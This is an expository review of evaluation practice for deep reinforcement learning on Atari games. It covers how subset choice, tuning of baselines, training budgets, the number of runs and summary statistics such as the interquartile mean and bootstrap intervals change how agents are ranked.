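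A more serious weakness of Atari-5 is that it predicts scores on the hard-exploration games poorly. Many algorithms do no better than random play in these games, so their scores there are of little use for predicting their medians, and a search for the subset that best predicts the median is unlikely to select these games. If an agent learned to play Montezuma's Revenge, its Atari-5 score would not rise. Its median over the full set of games would hardly rise either, since one game moves the middle of the list by at most a place or so. Aitchison and colleagues therefore suggest reporting results on these games individually, next to the Atari-5 score, if exploration matters for the method.

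### Comparisons that change with the games

Castro tested how the choice of games affects results by comparing DQN and Rainbow on several subsets, with five runs per game. Their ranking could reverse depending on the subset, even though Rainbow beats DQN comfortably on the full benchmark. Castro presents the results as a figure and does not say what share of all possible subsets would reverse the order, so the comparison shows that a reversal can happen but not that an ordinary subset is likely to cause one.

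We can use the number of games each agent wins to estimate the risk that a random subset reverses the result. Pham and colleagues introduce OPR, which gives an agent extra reward for actions that were common in its own best episodes. OPR scores higher than the published results for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on 36 of 49 games. If we draw five of the 49 at random, the chance that PPO wins at least three of them is about 11%. OPR's lead over self-imitation learning (SIL), which trains an agent to repeat its own good decisions, is only 26 games to 23. The chance that SIL wins at least three of five random games is 44%, so a sample that small is almost useless for deciding which is better. Someone who picks games after seeing the scores can distort the comparison much more. PPO leads OPR on 13 games, so they could choose a ten-game set in which PPO wins every game.

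*The Benchmark Lottery* reports how closely rankings of agents on single Atari games match their ranking over many games. Dehghani and colleagues used the scores of seven agents on 46 games to rank the agents on each game, then compared each ranking with the one by median score over all the games. They chose agents that learn from recorded play because such agents' results vary less between runs. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of agents that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The mean over the 46 games was about 0.49. Seven agents form 21 pairs, so a typical game puts five or six of them in the opposite order from the median ranking.

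The average of 0.49 is compatible with the R² of 0.864 for a single game in the Atari-5 study. The first figure covers all games for seven agents, while the second comes from one of the most predictive games and from agents of very different strength. Neither result supports choosing between two similar agents on the basis of one game.

The scores printed in *MHWA* contain a real reversal between two sets in the same paper. The main results cover 14 games, but the paper compares variants of its own design on just six: Assault, Carnival, Centipede, Name This Game, Phoenix and Space Invaders. Two of the older agents in its table swap places if we calculate their medians over those six games instead:

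| Median human-normalised score | 14 games | 6 of the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-QL | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| JOWA-40M | 36.0% | 61.8% |

The interquartile mean also reverses their order. The two strongest agents in the table stay ahead of the rest in both columns, as expected when the differences are large. The six games were chosen for their mix of difficulty levels and numbers of actions, so even a sensible selection can reverse a ranking. The paper also compares design variants on these games, and some of the differences between them are no larger than the one that reversed here.

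Changing the set of games also changes a single agent's headline score. OPR has a median of 148.4% over DQN's 49 games and 127.5% over 56 games. The same trained agents produced both numbers, so the seven extra games account for the whole drop of 21 points, about a seventh of the score. When games are sorted from highest to lowest score, the median of 49 games is the 25th score, and the median of 56 is midway between the 28th and 29th. Seven low-scoring additions would therefore move the median down three and a half places in the original list.

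The 21 points matter because OPR leads SIL by only 8.4 points on the 49 games. A reader who compared OPR's 56-game median with SIL's published 140.0% would see SIL ahead by 12.5 points, even though neither agent had played differently. Pham and colleagues say they used the 49 games for their main comparison because the older agents all have published scores for them. They disclose that this choice changes the headline median by 21 points, and that two frame skips multiplied in their setup, so their agents made one decision every 16 frames. The older agents used a skip of four, so using the same games did not make the comparison fair in other respects.

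### Separate games for tuning

A researcher who tunes an agent on certain games can't use its scores on those games as evidence of how well it plays others. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned on five games and tested on 50 others, and the 2018 review recommended the same. According to Castro, this practice has become less common, and papers now usually present results on a single set of games.

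This is probably partly because DQN's use of one set of hyperparameters for all games already seemed to offer some protection, and partly because published medians cover complete sets of games. A researcher who excludes five tuning games has a median over 52 games, which may differ considerably from one over 57, as OPR's case shows. The researcher can recalculate older agents' medians for the 52 games only if their papers give a score for each game.

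The division between games used for tuning and games used for testing is also less strict than it was in 2012. Dehghani and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers routinely copy hyperparameters and code from earlier successful work. An agent's designer may tune on five games and leave the other 52 untouched, but still use a network and learning rate that became popular because they did well on all 57. Repeated use of one test can in theory make its results meaningless, though several studies of popular image datasets and machine learning competitions found less of this overfitting than the theory allows. It is unclear whether the same holds for Atari, because researchers can't collect new games from the same source as easily as they can collect new photographs.

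Castro cites evidence that the best hyperparameters vary widely from game to game, so values tuned on five games may do badly on others. This lowers the final scores but makes them a more realistic estimate of how the agent would do on a game that nobody had tuned it for.

Atari-5 can restore the division between tuning and test games with only eight games. Aitchison and colleagues supply a second set for tuning (Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge) and reserve the five main games for the final test. The tuning set predicts the full median with an R² of 0.952, so an agent that improves on it will probably improve in general. *MHWA*, however, compares design variants on six games that are all among its 14 test games. If those comparisons influenced the final design, the agent had an advantage on nearly half of its test games. The paper also reports a separate trial on five games that the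 agent had not trained on, after a short period of further training on each. The agent scored 0.643 on a scale where DQN is 1, close to the 0.603 of an older agent of similar size. On the 14 games, measured against human scores, it scored 0.884 to the older agent's 0.529. The scales and procedures differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller one is better evidence of the agent's advantage on unfamiliar games.

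### Full set, standard subset or games that fit the question

The full set remains the best basis for a claim that an agent plays Atari games well in general. Researchers can't choose favourable games, and readers can calculate the result for any subset from the individual scores. But the full set takes so much compute that researchers often have to cut back elsewhere, usually on the number of runs. The 57 runs needed to train an agent once on every game would be enough to train it eleven times on each of the five games in Atari-5.

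A standard subset makes sense for researchers who don't have the resources to run the full set and would otherwise invent their own. Anyone can also calculate an Atari-5 score for an older agent without retraining it, provided its paper reports all five games. This excludes papers that report only DQN's 49 games, because Phoenix isn't among them. The larger worry is that Atari-5 would become less reliable if everyone adopted it. Its weights come from agents whose designers weren't trying to do well on these five games. Once researchers tune for them, an agent could improve in Phoenix and Double Dunk without improving much elsewhere, and its score would no longer predict the full median as it did before. If Atari-5 were used routinely, researchers would need to check it from time to time by running some agents on all 57 games.

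For research into why a method works, Castro argues against relying on any overall score and prefers to look at individual games. If a technique is supposed to help with rare rewards, seven games with rare rewards are a better test than 57 games, most of which it doesn't affect. Lintunen and Machado also look at individual games when they assess Wayfarer, whose skills are meant to help an agent explore over long periods. Wayfarer's largest gains on the challenging set were in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which supports their explanation but doesn't show whether the extra skills help or hinder the agent in the other 47 games.

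A stronger design includes games where the method should not help. Pham and colleagues expected OPR to do better in games that require exploration and worse in those that depend on quick reactions. Compared with SIL, its median difference was +2.5 percentage points in the 14 hard-exploration games and −13.2 in the other 35. This matches the predicted direction, but OPR beat SIL in only 9 of the 14, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42), and Pham and colleagues treat the result as descriptive. The test was still useful because it could have contradicted their prediction, which a set made up only of games where a method is expected to succeed can't do. Readers also can't tell such a set from one chosen after the results were in unless the researchers explain how they selected the games.

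Researchers can also choose games during the evaluation. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies procedures that repeatedly pick a game and two agents, look at a score for each, and update a ranking, aiming to reach the correct order with as few scores as possible. In simulations with existing Atari results, a method that searches for the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements clearly beat Elo, the rating system used in chess. When games disagreed strongly about the order, it helped to select games that represented the different rankings in proportion. These procedures are judged by how many scores they look at, but most of the cost in Atari research comes from training an agent on a game, which has to happen before there is a score. They would save money only if researchers waited to train each agent on a game until the procedure selected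 that combination.

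## Atari 100k and baselines that were not tuned

Agents usually train for 200 million frames on each game, which is more than a month of play, while people can learn many Atari games in minutes. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) tested how well an agent could do with about two hours of play. It allowed 100,000 agent steps on each of 26 games, a test now known as Atari 100k, and reported that its agent, SimPLe, learned much faster than Rainbow. Within about a year, two other studies found that Rainbow could match SimPLe with settings suited to the shorter training.

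### SimPLe's two hours of play

SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning) learns an imitation of the game and does most of its practice there. The imitation, or *world model*, is a neural network with about 74 million parameters. It takes the last four frames and an action, and predicts the next frame and the reward. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps, at random the first time.
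2. The world model trains on the recorded play.
3. The agent practises inside the world model and improves its policy with PPO. It usually plays 50 steps at a time from a recorded position, because prediction errors build up over longer stretches.

After 15 rounds, the agent has used 102,400 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the world model. The world model takes about 32 milliseconds to produce a frame, while the emulator takes about 0.4 milliseconds to run a step, so the world model is about 80 times slower. Training in the world model only makes sense if real experience is scarce, as it is for a robot.

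At 100,000 steps, SimPLe had a higher average score than Rainbow in 20 of the 26 games and than ordinary PPO in 23. In more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score, and in Freeway it needed more than ten times as many.

### The search for Rainbow's settings

Kaiser and colleagues described their Rainbow as highly tuned. Because earlier agents had rarely been tested with so little training, they searched for better hyperparameters instead of using the published ones. But they judged each setting by its average score in a single game, Pong, after 1 million steps, ten times the 100,000 used in the comparison. They left PPO at its standard settings.

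The chosen values suit long training. Rainbow stores its experiences in a *replay memory* and learns from samples of them. With these settings, it collects 20,000 steps before it starts learning, then updates its network after every fourth step. A run of 100,000 steps therefore allows only 80,000 / 4 = 20,000 updates. The search also covered learning from step 500 and updating after every step. Those values would have suited a short run much better, but they performed worse in tests of 1 million steps.

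Pong was also an unlucky choice. Rainbow scores −19.5 there after 100,000 steps, barely better than random play, but 20.6 after 1 million, close to the maximum of 21. A setting's final score in Pong is therefore a poor guide to how fast it learns at the start.

### Rainbow with settings for a short run

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to find SimPLe's lead surprising. When an agent replays a stored step, it gets exactly what a perfect model would have predicted from that position. So if an agent uses a learned model only to generate more experience from positions it has already seen, the model's errors can only make it do worse than it would with replay. The argument doesn't fully cover SimPLe, which continues for up to 50 steps beyond a recorded position, but it suggested that Rainbow should do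 better than it had.

They tested this with a version called data-efficient Rainbow. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, tested another, called Overtrained Rainbow. The main settings compare as follows:

| | Original Rainbow | Data-efficient Rainbow | Overtrained Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network updates | 1 every 4 steps | 1 per step | 8 per step |
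| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Updates in 100,000 steps | 20,000 | 98,400 | 640,000 |
| Rewards in a multi-step return | 3 | 20 | 3 |

The last row refers to the target that Rainbow's estimates move towards. DQN's target contains one reward, and Rainbow's contains *n* of them:

target = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿ × (estimated value *n* steps later)

With *n* = 20, a single update can use a reward to change the estimated value of a decision made 20 steps earlier. This takes several updates with *n* = 3, and a short run has a limited number of them.

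Both studies changed other things too. Data-efficient Rainbow has a smaller network and a higher learning rate. Overtrained Rainbow finishes most of its exploration within 50,000 steps and more often refreshes the copy of the network that supplies its targets.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested which of their changes mattered. Going back to one update every four steps hurt performance more than shortening the returns. Returns of 10 and 20 steps gave similar results, while 5 steps did much worse but still roughly matched SimPLe. In another test, the agent updated every four steps but drew four times as many stored experiences each time, so it processed the same amount of data as data-efficient Rainbow. It still scored significantly lower. Evidently, how often the network is updated matters as well as how much data it processes.

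Data-efficient Rainbow beat SimPLe in 17 of 26 games according to the paper, or 16 according to its printed scores. The comparison used SimPLe's scores from the first version of the SimPLe paper. Kaiser and colleagues later improved those scores by training the world model five times as long, and acknowledged that each agent then won 13 games. Kielak also found 13 each. SimPLe averaged 16.7 points in Freeway, where its advantage had been largest, compared with 27.9 for data-efficient Rainbow and 25 for Overtrained Rainbow.

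The papers use slightly different human and random scores, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The next table shows all the percentages recalculated with the reference scores in van Hasselt and colleagues' paper.

| Human-normalised score after 100,000 steps | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, tuned on Pong | 3.1% | 10% |
| SimPLe, first version | 9.8% | 36% |
| SimPLe, improved version | 13.4% | 33% |
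| Data-efficient Rainbow | 16.1% | 29% |
| Overtrained Rainbow | 20.4% | 26% |

Both adjusted Rainbows have a higher median score than SimPLe, but SimPLe has a higher mean than either. Its higher mean depends heavily on Crazy Climber, where it scored 207%. Without that game, the improved SimPLe's mean drops to 26%, and data-efficient Rainbow leads with 29%. The agents seem about equal in score, but SimPLe took more than three weeks to train, while Overtrained Rainbow finished within a day on eight processor cores.

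Kielak attributes SimPLe's apparent efficiency entirely to the extra updates. SimPLe has 126 times as many opportunities to update per real step as an ordinary agent, counting its practice in the world model, while Overtrained Rainbow has 32 times as many. The results show that extra updates are enough to match SimPLe, but they don't show that the world model contributes nothing. Testing that would require a version of SimPLe with fewer updates. Kielak also chose eight updates per step because that setting produced the best results, and doesn't mention using separate games to choose it, so Overtrained Rainbow's score may be somewhat inflated.

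A second comparison in the same paper suggests that SimPLe wasn't an isolated case. Episodic backward update (EBU) is a variant of DQN that learns from whole episodes, starting at the end. With 10 million frames of training, it had beaten DQN in 20 of 25 games. When Kielak let DQN update after every step, EBU beat it in only 14.

### How much of the lead was tuning

We can split SimPLe's original advantage into two parts, using the medians of the improved SimPLe and data-efficient Rainbow:

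SimPLe − Rainbow tuned on Pong = (SimPLe − data-efficient Rainbow) + (data-efficient Rainbow − Rainbow tuned on Pong)

13.4 − 3.1 = (13.4 − 16.1) + (16.1 − 3.1)

10.3 = −2.7 + 13.0

Rainbow gained 13.0 points from better settings alone, which is more than the whole 10.3-point gap, so the gap is not good evidence of an advantage from learning a world model. The share explained by tuning depends on the summary score. By the mean, SimPLe keeps a small lead, but tuning still accounts for most of the gap.

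This can easily happen without any intention to mislead. Researchers who introduce a new training budget develop their own agent for it, while the older agents keep settings from years of work on a different budget. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the original Rainbow may be tuned too closely to 200 million frames and data-efficient Rainbow too closely to 100,000 steps. If so, neither agent's hyperparameters are a safe default for other budgets.

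### Rankings at different training lengths

Kaiser and colleagues also printed scores for PPO and their Rainbow after longer training. The number of games in which each agent has the higher score changes dramatically:

| Training steps | PPO higher | Rainbow higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 18 | 8 |
| 500,000 | 4 | 22 |
| 1 million | 5 | 21 |

Some of PPO's early leads are tiny, such as 291.0 to Rainbow's 290.6 in Alien. But a comparison at 100,000 steps would still have ranked PPO first, and one at 500,000 steps would have ranked Rainbow first by a wide margin.

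It would be tempting to conclude that PPO learns faster and Rainbow catches up later. However, if we replace the 100,000-step Rainbow with data-efficient Rainbow, it beats the same PPO scores in 22 of 26 games. The reversal between 100,000 and 500,000 steps therefore came largely from Rainbow's settings. (PPO might also improve if somebody tuned it for the short run.)

SimPLe's advantage disappears with more training. Kaiser and colleagues found that it did poorly with 20,000 steps, but did nearly as well with 50,000 as with 100,000. It improved until 500,000 steps, by which point PPO had caught up. They note that agents which learn a model of their environment often improve quickly and then level off at a lower score. In this case, the change in ranking probably reflects a difference between the methods.

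### Which settings carry over

Castro cites a study by Obando-Ceron and colleagues as evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends on training length, but the study ranks hyperparameter values within an agent, such as batch sizes of 8 and 32. This helps explain how an agent's settings can determine which algorithm does better in a comparison.

The study tested 12 hyperparameters on two agents, data-efficient Rainbow and DrQ(ε), a DQN variant introduced in a 2021 statistical re-analysis of Atari 100k papers. Both agents played the 26 games of Atari 100k under two budgets, 100,000 steps and 10 million steps (40 million frames), with five runs for each setting, for a total of about 108,000 runs. Even the short runs took two to four hours each on a graphics processor, so the study must have taken more than 200,000 processor-hours.

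To summarise the results, Obando-Ceron and colleagues rank the values of each hyperparameter in every condition and treat values with overlapping results as ties. They then calculate a Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score:

THC = average over all values of (highest rank number − lowest rank number) / (number of values − 1)

A value that always has the same rank contributes 0, and one that is best in one condition and worst in another contributes 1. A high THC score means a researcher will probably have to retune the hyperparameter.

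Between budgets, the best values mostly failed to carry over:

| Hyperparameter | 100,000 steps | 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between network updates | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 does much better than 1 |
| Rewards in a multi-step return | about 10 is best | fewer is better, as few as 1 |
| Width of the image-processing layers | a quarter of the usual width is worst | a quarter of the usual width is best |
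| Layer normalisation in the later layers | worse than no normalisation | best option |
| Adam's ε | best below 0.00015 | best at 0.015 |

The first two rows are the settings that van Hasselt and colleagues had found most important when they adapted Rainbow, and moving them back works better with the longer budget. The last row is more surprising, because few researchers would think of tuning Adam's ε. Adam is the algorithm that converts errors into changes to the network, and ε is a small constant meant mainly to prevent numerical problems.

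The best hyperparameter values also varied widely between games. For DrQ(ε) with 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was best in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and worst in nearly all the other games. A discount of 0.99 was best for data-efficient Rainbow in 12 games but worst in Private Eye. In Gopher, the same agent scored about 28 times as much with one-step returns as with the default ten-step returns. This is an extreme case picked from a very large set of results, but it shows the risk of tuning an agent on Pong alone. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also question the common practice of tuning on three to five games.

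The best values agreed more often between the two agents. This is plausible, because both agents learn in much the same way and update equally often. The THC scores are weaker support than they appear, though. All of them were below 0.5 for this comparison, but two unrelated rankings of *m* values with no ties would have an expected score of (m + 1) / 3m, which is 0.4 for five values. Only scores well below this expected score are evidence of agreement.

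The scores between games have the opposite problem. The formula uses the most extreme ranks, and with 26 rankings instead of two, a value has many more chances to rank first in one game and last in another. Unrelated rankings of five values would give a score of almost 1. THC scores are therefore bound to be higher between games than between agents, and the difference doesn't measure how much less the settings transfer. The individual reversals don't depend on the formula, so they are the better reason to retune an agent for a new budget.

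### The 100k label since BBF

By 2023, scores on Atari 100k had risen far beyond SimPLe's. That year, Max Schwarzer and colleagues introduced BBF, which Castro describes as capable of superhuman performance within the 100,000 steps. They also trained it for longer to check that it could keep improving and wasn't overfitted to the short budget. This is a good precaution, given that Rainbow's settings had been tuned for long training and didn't suit the short budget.

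Some recent work with a budget of 100,000 has little in common with the original test. The STORI experiments, for example, used modified games. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) follows "the Atari100k setting" in a different sense, training agents on recordings of 100,000 game states for each of 57 Atari games. These agents don't play the game until the final evaluation, so they can't explore, and everything they learn depends on the quality of the recorded play. The scores are also scaled differently, so that 1 means an agent does as well as the player in the recordings, who may be much better or worse than the human reference player.

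Other current papers on learning from little data choose their own budgets. *MHWA* trained its agent on a tenth of an existing set of recordings. For comparison, it retrained a small version of an older agent, JOWA, on the same data with the same batch setting, but took a larger version's score from JOWA's own paper. The retrained baseline is more useful because we know what data it was trained on. Identical settings still don't guarantee a fair comparison, since a batch setting that suits one agent may lower the other's score.

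These scores should not be ranked with those of SimPLe, Rainbow and BBF. A paper that mentions "100k" should state whether the number counts steps of the agent's own play or steps of recorded experience, and whether the paper used the original 26 games.

### Giving every agent the same chance

The most direct remedy is to tune the old agent as thoroughly as the new one, which can take a lot of computation. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million processor-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 sets of recordings, 57 of them from Atari. They tried about 200 settings for most combinations of method and data. Agents that learn from recordings, as theirs did, may respond to tuning differently than agents that learn by playing, but there is no comparable study of Atari 100k.

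On the Atari recordings, the ranking of methods was close to final after the first 10 to 25 hyperparameter settings, although the best scores kept improving. The ranking took more settings to stabilize on robotics and other continuous-control tasks. Omi and colleagues recommend trying 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise. After tuning, two methods that simply copy the recorded play came first and second on Atari, ahead of three more elaborate ones. In 92% of the combinations they checked, changing the hyperparameters affected the score more than changing the random seed did. More runs can't make up for poor settings, so a researcher with a fixed amount of computation may do better to try more settings before repeating the best ones.

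Many groups have enough compute to run this search on Atari 100k. Trying 25 settings once on each of 26 games takes 650 runs, or 1,300 to 2,600 processor-hours per agent at the speeds Obando-Ceron and colleagues report. With 40 million frames, a run takes one to two days, so the same search would need 650 to 1,300 processor-days.

Giving every agent the same number of tuning trials doesn't guarantee equal treatment. An agent with many hyperparameters needs more trials than one with few, and an agent's inventors know better than anyone else which values to try. The trials must also train agents for as long as the test does. The values that Kaiser and colleagues list for Rainbow make 96 combinations. A complete search, with five runs of 1 million steps for each combination, would have used 480 million steps of Pong and still tuned Rainbow for the wrong training length.

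Steps used for tuning don't count towards the 100,000 that an agent officially uses. If a researcher tries 25 settings on the test games themselves, the winning agent has in effect used 2.5 million steps on each game. This may be acceptable if the goal is only to compare learning algorithms and every agent gets the same amount of tuning. But a robot's owner would have to pay for the failed trials as well. Papers that claim an agent needs little data should therefore report how many settings the researchers tried, on which games, and for how long.

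Reporting results for a range of settings would also show how much an agent's performance depends on having the right ones. Omi and colleagues average the scores from the best quarter of the settings they tried instead of publishing only the best score. In continuous control, this gave almost the same ranking as separate runs with new seeds, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.83 for two summary scores. This average relies less on one lucky result, but it still depends on which values the researchers searched.

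Reporting results at several training lengths takes little extra computation, because a long run passes through all the shorter lengths. But the score after 100,000 steps of a long run can differ from the final score of a run planned for 100,000, because many agents change their behaviour on a schedule. Data-efficient Rainbow, for instance, gradually adjusts how it weights replayed experiences, and reaches the final value after 100,000 steps instead of the 50 million used in the original Rainbow. A paper should state whether its short-run scores come from separate runs or from the early part of longer ones, and whether the settings stayed the same.

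Castro asks researchers to explain how the length of an experiment relates to their question. Papers have used 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames, and he suspects that researchers usually chose the length based on the computing power they had. This is a legitimate reason if they say so and limit their claims to that length. A researcher who wants to show that an agent learns quickly needs short runs with baselines tuned for them. To show that it eventually plays better, the researcher has to continue the runs until the learning curves level off, which takes longer in some games than in others.

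## Few runs and single summary scores

An agent's score also changes when researchers train it again with the same settings. The network starts from different random numbers, the agent explores differently and replays its experiences in another order, and even the graphics processor can introduce small differences. In the 2018 review, DQN's Breakout runs averaged 35.1 points, with a standard deviation of 22.6 between runs, so a paper based on a single run could easily have reported 15 or 55.

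Bellemare and colleagues trained each agent 30 times per game, but DQN's 2015 results came from a single run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) surveyed influential papers from several decades and found that five or fewer runs became common after DQN. Rainbow and MuZero each used one. Researchers did few runs mainly because each one takes so much computation. They then averaged each game's scores over the runs, took the median over games, and compared it with the medians in older papers, usually without reporting how much these numbers might change if the experiment were repeated.

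### A hundred runs of each agent

Agarwal and colleagues measured that variation on Atari 100k, where runs are short enough to repeat many times. They chose five agents:

- data-efficient Rainbow (DER) and Overtrained Rainbow (OTR), the two versions of Rainbow with settings for short training
- DrQ, which trains on slightly shifted copies of each image
- CURL, which learns to recognise two crops of the same image as belonging together
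- SPR, which learns to predict its own internal description of future images

They also included DrQ(ε), a version of DrQ with a more standard rate of random actions. Each agent had 100 runs on each of the 26 games, and DER had another 100 per game for checking the statistics. The total was 18,200 runs, which would take one graphics processor four to eight years at the speeds Obando-Ceron and colleagues later reported. Each run's score was its average over 100 episodes played after training.

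With so many runs available, they could imitate a typical paper by drawing a few runs per game at random and calculating the median human-normalised score. They repeated this thousands of times to see how much the median varied. With the three or five runs that papers typically used, it varied enough to change conclusions about which agent was better. OTR had a higher published median than DER (20.4% versus 16.1% in the previous section's table), but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be the better agent.

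The median is also biased, though less obviously. Suppose an agent's true average scores on three games are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, where 1 is the human score. Its true median is 0.2. In the second game, half of its runs score 0 and half score 0.4, while its scores in the other two games never vary. A researcher with one run per game is equally likely to get a median of 0.1 or 0.4. These average 0.25, which is 25% higher than the true median. With other scores, the estimate could be too low on average. For SPR, the typical median from 5 runs differed by 0.03 from the median from 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's lead of 0.08 over DrQ(ε). The size and direction of the bias varied between agents.

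Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on Atari 100k require closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. In one test, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, it took about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

### Rankings that depended on the protocol

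Most Atari 100k papers reported an agent's performance at the end of training, but the protocols for CURL and SUNRISE (an agent that combines several networks) involved taking a maximum over evaluations. In those comparisons, only the new agent's score had the upward bias of best-checkpoint scores.

When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with CURL's protocol, DER's score rose far above the one published for CURL. The change of protocol affected the score more than the choice of agent did. CURL's paper had ranked CURL ahead of DER, but the 100-run experiment strongly favoured DER when both agents were evaluated at the end of training. Much of SUNRISE's published improvement over DER also came from the difference in protocol, and extra runs would not have corrected either comparison.

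### Mean, median and interquartile mean

The choice of summary matters as much as the number of runs. Take eight invented human-normalised scores, one for each of eight games:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5, 12

The agent beats the human in only two of the eight games, but its mean score is 15.7 / 8 ≈ 1.96, almost twice the human level. The last game alone supplies 76% of the total.

The median is 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6. The score of 12 doesn't inflate it, but the median would also stay the same if the agent scored zero in its three weakest games or ten times as much in its three strongest.

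Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* (IQM). To calculate it, researchers pool all runs from all games, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Here this leaves four scores:

IQM = (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.525

The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, whereas the mean drops none and the median drops almost half from each end. Because the IQM uses more of the scores than the median does, it varies less from one set of runs to the next, so researchers need fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

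The *optimality gap* measures how far an agent falls short of a target, usually the human score of 1. Scores above the target count as a shortfall of zero:

optimality gap = (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 0.475

Lower values of this measure are better. It includes the weakest games but doesn't count improvement beyond the target, so it can't distinguish between two agents that both beat the human reference in every game.

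| Measure | Value in the example | Change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.96 | almost none, but the score of 12 outweighs all the others together |
| Median | 0.5 | the three lowest scores drop to 0 |
| IQM | 0.525 | the two lowest scores rise to 0.2 |
| Optimality gap | 0.475 | the score of 1.5 drops to 1 |

"IQM" can also refer to different calculations. *MHWA* gives its agent an IQM of 0.884 in one table and 0.867 in another, from the same three runs per game. The first comes from pooling all 42 scores before trimming, and the second is the average of three IQMs, one for each run over the 14 games.

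### Intervals from resampled runs

A summary score needs some indication of how much it might change with new runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *stratified bootstrap* interval, which estimates this from the runs that a researcher already has. With *N* runs per game, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each game separately, draw *N* scores at random from its *N* runs. A run can be drawn more than once, so some will appear twice and others not at all.
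2. Pool the drawn scores from all games and calculate the IQM, or whichever summary the paper uses.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

"Stratified" means the draws are separate for each game, so every game keeps its share of the total. Three runs on one game allow only ten different draws, which is too few for a useful interval, but three runs on each of 26 games allow 10²⁶ combinations.

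More combinations don't fully make up for having few runs, however. The bootstrap treats the observed runs as if they were all the runs that could occur, and a small sample usually varies less around its own average than around the true one. For a mean score, the interval is too narrow by a factor of roughly

√((N − 1) / N)

This comes to about 18% with three runs, 11% with five and 5% with ten. With one run per game, the interval has no width because every draw returns the same score. Agarwal and colleagues tested the intervals against their large set of runs and found them satisfactory for the median and the IQM with about ten or more runs. Many papers that report such intervals use only three or five runs.

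For a single game, researchers can use the ordinary interval for an average. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives it as

average ± t × s / √n

where *s* is the standard deviation between *n* runs and *t* is a multiplier that grows as *n* gets smaller. The margin is about 2.5*s* with three runs, 1.2*s* with five, 0.7*s* with ten and 0.2*s* with a hundred. The textbook prefers the bootstrap for scores combined over several tasks, since reinforcement learning scores are often lopsided or contain extreme values.

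*CRAX* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, shows the same effect. With two runs, the margin was about 90% of the average score. It fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, and more runs reduced it little further. But on two of the eight tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores. A narrow interval from three runs may therefore reflect a consistent agent or just chance.

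### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A *performance profile* shows, for every possible score τ, the share of all runs that scored higher than τ, so it doesn't require choosing a single summary. In the example with eight scores, the profile is at 87.5% for τ = 0, 50% for 0.5, 25% for 1 and 12.5% for 2. If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, that agent is ahead by any reasonable summary of the pooled scores. If the curves cross, one agent may have fewer complete failures and the other more exceptional scores, and which one ranks first depends on the summary.

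The profile doesn't show which score came from which game. Two agents could have identical profiles even if each played well only on the games where the other failed.

The *probability of improvement* compares agents game by game. It is the chance that a random run of agent A scores higher than a random run of agent B on the same game, averaged over games. Suppose A's three runs on a game score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and B's score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A wins six of the nine pairings, so its probability of improvement on this game is 67%. Ties count as half a win, and 50% means that neither agent tends to do better.

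This measure doesn't reflect the size of an improvement. An agent that wins narrowly in six games out of ten and fails completely in the other four can have a probability of improvement of 60%. Agarwal and colleagues offer it in addition to the IQM and the profiles, and provide a free software library, rliable, that calculates all of them.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

There doesn't seem to be a recent count of how many Atari papers use these tools. The number of runs per paper ranges from one to a hundred.

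"Deep Reinforcement Learning" rejects results from single runs: "Reporting one seed is not evaluation. It is an anecdote." But the main result in Pham and colleagues' 2026 paper on OPR comes from one run on each of 49 games. This is stronger evidence than one run on one game, because good and bad luck in different games partly cancel out. OPR's lead over PPO in 36 of the games would be hard to explain by luck alone, though the two agents also differ in their networks and frame skip.

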